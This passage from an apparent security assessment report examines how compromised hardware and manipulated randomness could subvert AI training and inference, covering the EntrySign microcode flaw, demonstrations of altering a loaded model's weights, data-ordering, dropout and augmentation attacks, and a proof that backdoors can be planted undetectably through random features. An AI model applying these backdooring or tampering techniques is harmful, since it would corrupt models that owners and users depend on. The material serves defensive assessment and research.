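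Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that a complete fix for the flaw needs a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, from the computer's manufacturer. Updating the operating system alone is not enough, so an assessor who wants to rule out EntrySign on an AMD server should check its BIOS version as well as its software.

### Ts'o and Kelsey on hostile processors

Eleven years before EntrySign became public, two experts argued over whether a hostile CPU was worth worrying about. One was Kelsey (2014, in *Entropy Attacks!*), the NIST cryptographer who had once asked where Dual EC's point Q came from. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, he suggested an order in which software could read its entropy sources, then called the precaution "probably pointless paranoia". If the CPU is evil, he wrote, "it's probably impossible to get much security".

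Ts'o (2014) replied the same day in *Entropy Attacks!*. He was willing to believe that Intel's random number generator was subverted, because it is a standalone component. He found it harder to believe that the execution engine, the part of the CPU that carries out programs, had been rigged to snoop on memory. He estimated that 10 to 100 times as many engineers would be in a position to notice, and only one of them would need Edward Snowden's courage to make it public.

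Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer who knows about a rigged noise circuit has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret. If five engineers know, the probability that it stays secret is 0.99^5, or about 95%. With 50 engineers the probability falls to about 61%, and with 500 it is under 1%.

Ts'o also thought that even if a CPU read the other sources and used grinding to weaken a key, the gain would be too small to justify the risk of destroying one of America's largest technology companies. He thought the NSA would do better to recruit somebody inside a certificate authority, one of the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites.

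Kelsey was describing what follows if the whole CPU is hostile, and Ts'o was arguing that such a CPU was unlikely, so they were not quite contradicting each other. In terms of access levels, Ts'o thought a buyer could reasonably worry about level 1 and mostly ignore levels 3 and 4.

EntrySign weakens Ts'o's estimate of the labour involved. Rizzo, Janke and colleagues state in their summary that they could run arbitrary microcode and modify the behaviour of x86 instructions, the ones that Intel and AMD processors execute. They were a small team of outsiders who had to work out the microcode format themselves, whereas a vendor already knows the format and can sign its own updates. Because RDRAND runs through microcode, the generator is also less standalone than Ts'o supposed. Its noise circuit may be separate, but the instruction that delivers the numbers is part of the machinery he considered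 hard to corrupt.

His argument about secrecy holds up better. The Google researchers exploited and reported a mistake, so nobody at AMD had a plot to leak. The mistake lasted through several generations of processors, so a serious weakness in this machinery can go unnoticed for years. But a deliberate change that many employees kept quiet about would be stronger evidence against his argument. None of the evidence so far involves a vendor corrupting its own execution engine.

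EntrySign supports Kelsey's view where secrets are concerned. SEV-SNP was a serious attempt to protect data from the people who control a server, and it failed once they could change how the processor carried out instructions. But Kelsey was thinking about cryptographic keys. A key can leak without any sign, and no later check can make it secret again. "Impossible to get much security" is too pessimistic for catching wrong results in a training run, because the owner can repeat the work on another vendor's machine and notice that the answers disagree.

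A buyer worried about a saboteur with brief access to one circuit can reasonably assume level 1, and Ts'o's reasoning still supports that choice. A buyer who distrusts the CPU's vendor as a whole should assume level 4, because the vendor also writes and signs the microcode.

### Tampering with a model after it has loaded

An adversary can reach level 4 without the chip's vendor. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published research done in partnership with NVIDIA. Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes a demonstration of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting anything.

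A company can verify a model's files before loading them, but a sufficiently privileged component can still alter the weights afterward, in the memory of the host or the GPU. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), uses the term "integrity gap" for the difference between what the company verified and what is now producing answers.

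Several parts of a server have the necessary privileges. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices, and describes the host as the easiest target. The management processor, which is easy to overlook, is a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely, even when the main operating system is not running. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on such processors, calls them "a potential compromise plane" and warns that such a compromise can be difficult or even impossible to detect.

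*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives two of the results. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model they had tampered with advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium told reporters that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. It demonstrated the attacks on NVIDIA's platform but considers other hardware vulnerable.

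NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory protections block the attack paths. Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger, but NVIDIA took part in the research and two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings. The demonstrations are good evidence that the attacks can work, though not that anyone has used them. Both demonstrations changed the loaded model rather than its random numbers, so extra entropy would not have prevented either result.

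### Allegations about AI accelerators

The Chinese government made the most public accusation against an accelerator vendor at the end of July 2025, when its cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator asserted that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

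The statement bases this allegation on what unnamed experts had revealed, not on any test of an H20. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes the regulator's concern more cautiously, as potential "tracking and positioning" capabilities.

NVIDIA denied it within days. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* stated that NVIDIA chips have none of these things and should not have them. The company argued that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the 1993 Clipper chip, which the NSA designed to give the government access to encrypted messages and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, who wrote the post, had been a US government cybersecurity official.

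A buyer who cannot inspect the chips cannot verify a denial from the company under suspicion. The argument about hackers is reasonable against crude kill switches but weaker against a kleptographic backdoor, which is useless to anyone without the private key.

Beijing's later conduct does not settle the question either. The Washington Examiner cites a January 2026 Reuters report that China had cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy NVIDIA's H200 accelerator. Reuters's sources described a government balancing its need for AI chips against its wish to build up domestic suppliers. Officials may have stopped believing the allegation, or they may have approved the purchases because they needed the chips, even though they still distrusted them.

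The suspicion had a basis, because some American lawmakers did want location checks. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. One proposal is for a GPU to reply to signals in a way that helps verify its location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says such checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the new function could give attackers a way in.

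Congress had not passed the bill by late November 2026. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defense bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Rehman wrote on November 18 that the defense bill was still under negotiation and that its final text should appear in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

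Under the committee's version of the bill, as Rehman quotes it, a "chip security mechanism" can use software, firmware or hardware, but it can also be physical, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would qualify without any function inside the chip. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. If the bill passes in this form, a buyer still could not tell from the law alone whether a particular accelerator contains a location check.

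NVIDIA may find such a check easier to build than its industry has suggested. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalled NVIDIA's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

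On December 3, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony, he added that NVIDIA had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A tool for finding smuggled chips is not evidence of a hidden kill switch. NVIDIA distinguishes optional software under the customer's control from a backdoor, and by that standard the test is whether customers know about a function and can turn it off.

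The whole dispute is about tracking chips' location and shutting them down remotely. The Chinese regulator's quoted complaint does not mention predictable random numbers or altered computations, the threats that would matter for a training run. A buyer who cannot audit an accelerator has neither a public finding that it is compromised nor independent proof that it is safe. The cautious assumption is still level 4, because the chip runs the computation whether or not the allegation is true.

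## Listing what the pipeline uses randomness for

After deciding what a suspect chip might do, an assessor still has to find out what the software uses the chip's random numbers for, because predictable numbers are harmless in some uses and dangerous in others. Researchers often publish the seed of a training run so that others can repeat it, and this doesn't make the model less secure, but publishing an encryption key would expose the data it protects.

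Keys must be secret, and so must the noise that some training programs add to protect people's privacy. For most other uses, the numbers can be public, but nobody should be able to choose them or steer them toward a preferred value. Almost all uses also need the correct distribution, meaning that values occur with the right frequencies. The table draws mainly on the survey by Prabhu and colleagues, which lists the distribution that each technique requires and what an attacker might gain from it.

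| Use | Secrecy | Freedom from influence | Correct distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys for encryption and signing | Needed | Needed | Every key equally likely |
| Noise for differential privacy | Needed | Needed | Gaussian (a bell curve) or Laplace |
| Splitting data into training and test sets | Not needed | Needed | Every split equally likely |
| Choice and order of training data | Not needed | Needed | Every example equally likely |
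| Augmentation (random changes to training examples) | Not needed | Needed | Usually uniform within a range |
| Initial weights | Not needed | Needed | Gaussian or uniform, with a spread that depends on the layer's size |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | Not needed | Needed | Same chance for every unit |
| Token sampling (choosing each piece of an answer) | Not needed | Needed | The model's own probabilities |

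Engineers usually notice errors in the distribution quickly. Under a standard rule, the initial weights for one common type of layer with 4,096 inputs come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(2/4096), or about 0.022. If a fault raised that to 1, signals would grow about 45-fold at every layer, and the engineers would probably see training fail almost at once.

Protective noise is an exception. If privacy noise is too weak, the model usually becomes more accurate, so its developers have no reason to investigate. Randomised smoothing uses noise to certify that small changes to an input won't fool a classifier, and a fault in that noise can also make a model look safer than it is.

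### Uses that fail when somebody can predict them

Keys fail as soon as an adversary can predict them, as the Dual EC attacks showed. Privacy noise fails in the same way, though less obviously. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a computation on many people's data. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record and any set S of possible results,

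P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding a particular person's record to the data makes any given result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Training software usually achieves this by adding noise to the gradients, the numbers that determine how far to adjust each weight. If a gradient is 2.0 and the noise is 0.7, the program releases 2.7. Someone who can regenerate the noise can subtract 0.7 to recover the true value. For that person, M is not random. Each dataset leads to one fixed result, which may have probability 1 with the record and 0 without it. In that case, no value of ε satisfies the inequality unless δ is 1, which means there is no privacy guarantee.

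A rigged noise circuit at access level 1 is therefore most dangerous to keys and privacy noise, which are also the uses that mixing helps most. For privacy noise, though, mixing works only if the library seeds a cryptographic generator from the mixture. Prabhu and colleagues found that most privacy libraries lack a cryptographic generator.

### Generators and seeds in the common frameworks

PyTorch and TensorFlow both run Philox on an accelerator and normally seed it from the operating system, though PyTorch on 32-bit Windows takes its seed from the clock. On the CPU, PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister. JAX defaults to ThreeFry, which Salmon and colleagues introduced with Philox, and leaves the seed to the user.

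Keras is a set of simpler commands that run on top of these frameworks. According to the survey, it sets its seed to the fixed string "global_seed" by default. The version of Keras built into TensorFlow picks a whole number between 1 and a billion as its seed, which gives less than 30 bits of entropy.

These defaults matter little for shuffling data or setting initial weights. Those uses need a seed that a saboteur cannot easily influence, and a fixed, published seed meets that need even though everyone can predict it. The same seed would be useless for privacy noise, which has to be unpredictable.

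Prabhu and colleagues examined six libraries that add such noise. Two of them, FedML-AI and TensorFlow Federated, are for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data.

| Library | Generator | Default seed | Cryptographic generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacus | PyTorch's | Operating system | Optional |
| TensorFlow Privacy | TensorFlow's | Operating system for noise on gradients; clock for noise on combined updates | None |
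| Diffprivlib | Python's secrets module or NumPy's | Operating system | Available |
| JAX Privacy | JAX's | The user | None |
| FedML-AI | PyTorch's | Operating system | None |
| TensorFlow Federated | TensorFlow's | Clock | None |

A cryptographic generator may be available but not in use. Opacus leaves its own off by default because it slows training, and recommends that developers turn it on for the final run. The add-on that supplies the generator has not been updated since 2021 and does not work out of the box with current versions of Opacus and PyTorch. The survey team had to build it from source to test RNGGuard, a tool that replaces insecure random-number calls.

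TensorFlow Federated has the weakest seed of the six apart from those that users choose badly. Its server combines the participants' updates and adds noise to the result, so that one participant cannot work out another's data. It takes the seed for this noise from its clock and increases it by a fixed amount each round. Prabhu and colleagues consider a malicious participant who can estimate the server's start time to within a 10-second window. If the clock counts in microseconds, the number of possible seeds is

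10 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000

and log₂(10,000,000) is about 23.3, so the seed has only about 23 bits of entropy however many digits it has. The participant can try every candidate offline, recompute the noise for each round and subtract it from the updates that the server sent out. A computer that checked a thousand seeds a second would finish in less than three hours. Even someone who knew only the date would have about 86 billion candidates, or 36 bits, far short of the 128 bits that designers commonly want for a key.

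Nobody has to tamper with a chip to do this. Better entropy sources would not prevent it, because the library never takes this seed from the operating system's pool. An assessor who checked only the noise circuits and the mixing would miss the problem.

An audit of the library's output might also miss a weak generator. Prabhu and colleagues ran DeltaSiege, a tool that searches for privacy violations, on Opacus and found roughly as many violations with the cryptographic generator as without it.

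### Experiments that changed only the random choices

Four studies published between 2019 and 2023 examined what an attacker could do to a model by controlling choices that software should make at random. Although they are dated and mostly used small image classifiers, they are still the clearest evidence of what an attacker can achieve by influencing each kind of random choice.

**Data order.** Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The program shuffles the training examples, deals them out in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. One pass through the data is an epoch. To a first approximation the order of the batches makes no difference, because the adjustments add up to the same total. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, exploited the next term in the approximation. After one epoch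 the weights θ are

θ_end = θ_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ + …

Here η is the size of each step, gⱼ is the gradient that batch j would give at the start of the epoch, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. In the second, each batch interacts only with earlier batches, so the order affects the result. Random shuffling stops these small effects from all pushing the weights in a harmful direction.

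The attacker in this study could not see the model or alter any image or label. They used their own smaller model to judge which examples were difficult, then reordered the data to harm training. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, reordering whole batches cut a network's test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Its accuracy on the training images stayed above 99%, so an engineer might have mistaken the attack for ordinary overfitting.

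Moving individual images between batches did far more damage. The best test accuracy was 26% to 31%, which the network reached in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing. After that, its accuracy was little better than chance. In another experiment, the attacker interfered only during the tenth epoch, and the model's accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100.

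Rearranging whole batches was much less effective when the program drew fresh batches every epoch, as training software commonly does. It then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points. On AGNews, a collection of news articles, it made almost no difference even when the program reused the same batches, though moving individual articles between batches reduced accuracy from 91% to 57% in one case.

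Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, which make a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern laid over a picture. The attacker replaced the contents of some batches with other genuine images from the dataset, which goes beyond reordering. One trigger worked on 91% of images when the attacker could see the model and on up to 68% when they could not. Ordinary poisoning, which alters the training images, achieved over 99%. A second trigger of the same strength never averaged more than 34%.

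The paper's conclusion says that "stochastic gradient descent, like cryptography, depends on randomness", and warns that a backdoored random number generator can undermine a neural network. The experiments support the first point better than the second. The attacker chose each order of the training data with knowledge of that data, and would need to compromise the data-loading software, the operating system or the storage to do so. A rigged noise circuit can at most choose a seed. A 64-bit seed can select no more than 2^64 of the about 2^708,000 possible orders of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so almost certainly no seed gives an order like the ones that did the damage.

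**Augmentation.** Programs often crop, rotate or blur training pictures at random so that a model does not learn to depend on irrelevant details. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes three backdoors hidden in this step, only one of which worked purely through the random settings. That backdoor left the labels unchanged and used only pictures that ordinary augmentation could have produced. On CIFAR-10, its trigger worked on 85% to 96% of images, depending on the batch size, while accuracy on normal images fell by 4 to 5 percentage points.

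An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might notice that loss. Rance and colleagues add that the attack took noticeable computing time and that careful inspection of the source code could reveal it. Their simplest backdoor reduced accuracy less, but it also changed labels, so its results don't isolate the effect of manipulating randomness.

**Dropout.** In each training step, dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, often half, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any of them. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) gives an attacker control over only which units are switched off. The attacker switches off the right number of units and all the remaining values are valid, so someone checking that each operation in the training run followed its rules would find nothing wrong.

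One version of the attack held accuracy to 10–12% on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is about the same as guessing. Another left the model recognising at most 0.5% of the images in a class the attacker had chosen. The subtlest version targeted precision, the share of the images a model assigns to a class that actually belong to it. For one of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, precision fell from 81.7% to 47.1%, while overall accuracy stayed within its usual variation. A customer who checked only overall accuracy would have accepted this model.

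Crude interference did much less damage. When the attacker always switched off the units for the first half of each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. The attacks that worked well needed access to the values passing through the network or the labels of the examples, and a noise circuit has no access to either.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could deny such an attack, because honest dropout might have picked the same units by chance. They also think recording every dropped unit would take too many resources. With a counter-based generator such as Philox, the owner doesn't need that record, because they can use the seed and the position in the stream to work out which units an honest run would have dropped.

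**Initial weights.** The attack in the earliest of the four studies needed the least information. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) reordered a network's random starting weights. This left the weights' average and spread unchanged but shut down much of the network. Accuracy dropped from over 98% to near 50% on MNIST, from over 90% to slightly above 50% on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and from 65% to 50% on CIFAR images. Neither the weight statistics nor the training error looked suspicious.

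A saboteur would be very unlikely to find a seed that carries out this attack, even though the attack does not depend on the training data and the search could be done in advance. In its simplest form, the arrangement separates the larger half of a layer's weights from the smaller half. Grosse and colleagues give a formula for the probability of this happening by chance, which is about 1 in 10^29 for a layer of only 100 weights. A saboteur who could try all 2^64 seeds would have roughly one chance in five billion of finding a suitable one. The chance is far smaller for real layers, which have many more weights.

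In all four studies, the attacker controlled the software that used the random numbers. A vendor could do the same at access level 4, where the main defense is replay rather than extra entropy.

### A backdoor planted with randomness alone

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for a restricted kind of learning, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. No efficient test of the finished model can find this backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This is a stronger result than an experiment can give, since an experiment can show only that particular tests miss a backdoor.

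In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. The model passes every check the bank can make, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change a few details of any application so slightly that nobody would object, and the model approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants for years.

The proof covers a method called Random Fourier Features, in which the first layer of the network is random and stays as it is. For an input x, the classifier computes

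h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The program draws the vectors gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and the numbers bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company follows this procedure on the bank's own data, except that it draws the gᵢ and bᵢ from a different distribution that conceals a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

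The altered vectors look Gaussian to anyone without the secret, even an inspector who has the complete model, the training data and the random numbers. Distinguishing them from real Gaussian vectors would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. As with the encrypted counter, a working test would break the underlying cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different hardness assumption, for random networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative.

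A large language model is far from either case, because its training changes the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, because the company uses it by adding the same secret key to every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the key. Using a kleptographic backdoor such as Dual EC does not reveal its key in this way.

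Later work makes random numbers look more important as a place to hide a backdoor, because it rules out a more familiar one, the labels of poisoned training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through these labels. If such training can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule for recognising it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

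This is some comfort to a defender who can collect labelled examples of the trigger, though these may be hard to collect if the attacker rarely uses it. But the proof does not cover tampering with training randomness or editing the weights directly, which Kaneko names as the channels that earlier cryptographic backdoors used.

The defense is to control where the random numbers come from, because examining them afterward is hopeless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the randomness, or that the trainer could prove it had sampled correctly. They also suggest a form of mixing, in which several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together through a coin-flipping protocol so that no single participant can decide the outcome.

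Requiring the trainer to expand a seed it did not choose would work well with a generator like Philox, because anyone could run the generator again and compare the result with the gᵢ and bᵢ in the model. Vectors with a secret direction would not match, even though they look random by themselves.

### The uses that matter for a large language model

Cryptographic keys protect a large language model's weights and its users' conversations throughout the model's life, and an attacker can defeat them just by predicting the random numbers used to generate them. Privacy noise is equally vulnerable to prediction, but it matters only in training runs that promise differential privacy. A developer who makes that promise should check the software library's random number generator and seed before checking the chip's generator.

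Among the random choices in training itself, the selection and order of the data deserve the most attention. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) provides some evidence that order affects language models. One set of experiments varied where poisoned examples fell during the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The attack succeeded most often when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, and enough clean training afterward reduced its success to nearly zero. Normal random shuffling already spreads examples evenly, so this attacker would have gained nothing by subverting it.

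Control over which examples the model sees may be more useful to an attacker. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments that used a selection method by Aden-Ali and colleagues to choose 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a pool of 740,000, based on another model's scores. Training on the chosen pairs strengthened a targeted trait, either sycophancy or misalignment, more than training on a random subset did. The researchers selected the pairs deliberately and did not attack any random number generator, but a developer who believes that a subset is random has good reason to recompute it from a recorded seed.

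Initial weights matter only at the start of the first training run. The owner can easily check them by regenerating them on another machine and comparing the two copies before spending money on training. Fine-tuning mostly avoids the risk because it starts from existing weights. Augmentation matters little for text because its usual operations are for images, and dropout matters little for the many language models that train without it. Token sampling matters mainly because it could be used to smuggle out secrets. Published defenses against leaks through model output, such as the one Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, check each token against the seed that should have produced it, so they assume trusted randomness.

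## Testing the generator and reading the result

Developers can test random numbers at several points between the noise circuit and the tensor. Health tests examine the raw noise inside the chip, and self-tests check that the digital circuits after it compute correctly. Statistical suites examine the generator's output, and distribution tests examine the numbers after software has shaped them into a bell curve or another distribution the program needs. Engineers designed these tests mainly to catch accidental faults, so even a test that does this very well can be useless against a saboteur.

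### A statistical test worked by hand

Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, describe the best-known suite, which NIST publishes as SP 800-22. It has 15 tests, and they recommend starting with the frequency test, which checks whether 0s and 1s are about equally common. The tester counts each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, adds these up to get S, and computes

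s = |S| / √n

P = erfc(s / √2)

where n is the number of bits and erfc is a standard function found in most mathematical software. P is the probability that a perfect generator would produce a sequence at least this unbalanced.

Suppose 100 bits contain 60 ones and 40 zeros. Then S is 20, s is 20/10 = 2, and P is about 0.046, so a perfect generator would produce a result at least this uneven about one time in 22. The sequence passes because P is above the usual threshold of 0.01. Now suppose 1,000 bits contain 600 ones. S is 200, s is about 6.3, and P is about one in four billion, so the sequence fails. Both sequences are 60% ones, but 100 bits are too few for the test to detect the bias. A sequence of 100 bits fails only if it has at least 63 ones or at least 63 zeros, while a sequence of a million bits fails if 50.13% of its bits are ones or 50.13% are zeros.

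The sequence 010101… has as many ones as zeros, so it gets the best possible score on the frequency test, P = 1, although anyone could predict it. The runs test, which counts unbroken strings of identical bits, rejects it. Each test detects one kind of pattern, and Rukhin and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests is complete.

With a threshold of 0.01, a perfect generator fails each test about once in 100 attempts. If the 15 tests were independent, it would fail at least one of them in about 14% of runs, so a single failure is a reason to repeat the test on fresh data. The opposite mistake, accepting a bad generator, has no fixed rate, because a sequence can be non-random in infinitely many ways. Larger suites reduce that risk for ordinary defects, but they cannot detect the encrypted counter either. BigCrush, a suite in the TestU01 software library, runs more than a hundred tests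 on far more data.

### What a NIST pass is worth

NIST (2022) announced that it would revise SP 800-22, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators", which is how vendors most often use it. In late May 2026 the 2010 edition by Rukhin and colleagues was still in force, with a notice that NIST had decided to revise it. *Testing the tests*, an analysis meant to help with the revision, found imprecise constants and wrong worked examples in the document, as well as bugs in the official software.

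An assessor who reads that a product "passes the NIST tests" should therefore ask which document the vendor means. The SP 800-90 series is more relevant. SP 800-90B, the part on entropy sources, dates from January 2018, and NIST (2025) keeps a list of possible corrections to it that are not yet official. NIST removed Dual EC from SP 800-90A, the part on generator algorithms. SP 800-90A is due for a second revision, and NIST (2025) invited comments on it between September and November 2025.

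### Health tests on the raw noise

Raw noise needs separate tests because a good noise circuit usually fails the statistical suites. A circuit with the same min-entropy as the Google source that NIST certified could typically produce 590 ones in 1,000 samples, a result with a P-value of about one in 80 million. Its output is still usable after conditioning. NIST says that tests like those in SP 800-22 will almost always fail such a source and are no use for monitoring it. An encrypted counter would pass these tests.

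Health tests instead compare the circuit with the vendor's own claim about its entropy. The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row, where

C = 1 + 20/H, rounded up

H is the claimed min-entropy per sample, and the 20 sets the false-alarm rate at about one in a million (2^20). For the Google source, with H = 0.76214, the test raises an alarm after 28 identical bits in a row. The adaptive proportion test takes one bit and counts how often its value appears in a window of 1,024 bits. If the vendor claims 0.8 bits of min-entropy per sample, the likelier value should appear up to about 588 times on average, and the test raises an alarm at 664.

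These tests use few enough resources to run continuously, but NIST warns that they usually catch only gross failures. In its example, a source that should supply eight bits of min-entropy per sample drops to four, and the repetition count test needs about a million samples to detect the drop. By then, the chip may already have released the poor output, because the tests don't hold samples back while they run. The chip must also run these tests on at least 1,024 samples before first use.

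NIST's validation procedure is more thorough. The vendor states how much entropy the source provides, and a laboratory makes its own estimates from at least a million raw samples, plus 1,000 samples taken after each of 1,000 restarts. The final figure is the lowest of these estimates, including the vendor's. A source can look unpredictable in one long recording and yet repeat the same output after every restart. The restart samples would therefore expose a chip like the one Callas described, with a seed fixed in the factory, if it began again from the same point each time, but not if its output differed after each restart.

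For a buyer who distrusts the vendor, the weak point is the source of the samples. The laboratory may collect them or watch the vendor do it, but NIST also lets the vendor prepare the data in advance and sign a statement that it followed the documented procedure. An assessor should find out which happened, because if the vendor prepared the data in advance, the certificate depends on the vendor's honesty.

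Self-tests of the digital circuits give even less protection, because a saboteur can make the result match the stored answer, as in the Juniper and Becker cases.

### Tampering with the noise in a safety certificate

All these tests examine bits, but many machine-learning programs use numbers drawn from a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues investigated whether an attacker who controlled only the random number generator could distort those numbers enough to undermine randomised smoothing without anyone noticing.

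The method adds Gaussian noise to an image thousands of times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the class that comes up most often. From the results it calculates p, a cautious lower estimate of how often that class wins. The certified radius is then

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. If p rises to 0.99, R rises to 0.58. The certificate says that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the answer. R is the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values, and the method allows a 0.1% chance of error.

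The guarantee holds only if the noise is Gaussian. If it isn't, the program still reports a radius, so an analyst might trust a classification that an opponent could easily overturn. In earlier work that Dahiya and colleagues cite, an attacker had a 17% chance of succeeding with changes of up to 1.5 times the true radius, and a 53% chance with changes of up to twice the true radius.

The experiment used 500 test images from CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-110, an image classifier with 110 layers. For each image, the program drew 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 to certify it. Dahiya and colleagues first drew the noise from four other distributions instead of the bell curve. The attack worked, but two of the four were detectable because they ruined the classifier's accuracy. With uniform noise, the classifier was still right on only 128 of the 374 images it had originally classified correctly.

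They then made subtler changes to PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Some versions made the noise lopsided, some bunched it toward the centre, and some pushed it outward. The table shows the strongest and mildest versions of the first two kinds. The frequency test column gives the number of passes in 1,000 runs, each on a sequence of a million bits. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980. The last column gives the P-value from one run of the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how closely a sample fits a bell curve.

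| Noise | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images with the radius overstated at least 1.5 times | Frequency test passes | Shapiro-Wilk P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | None | 991 | 0.203 |
| Lopsided, strongest | 81 times | 28% | 0 | Below 10^−43 |
| Lopsided, mildest | 18 times | 9% | 299 | 0.000002 |
| Bunched, strongest | 41 times | 26% | 0 | Below 10^−23 |
| Bunched, mildest | 6 times | 7% | 309 | 0.045 |

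The versions that pushed the noise outward did much less harm and never overstated a radius by more than about 2.1 times.

An 81-fold overstatement is possible only where the correct radius was about 0.01 or less, because the formula gives a radius of only about 0.8 in this set-up even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image agree. At such a small radius, the classifier was barely certain of its answer. The overstatement is still harmful, because it can make a worthless certificate look like a good one, but it doesn't mean that typical certificates were wrong by anything close to that factor. The share of images with a radius overstated at least 1.5 times is a better measure of the damage.

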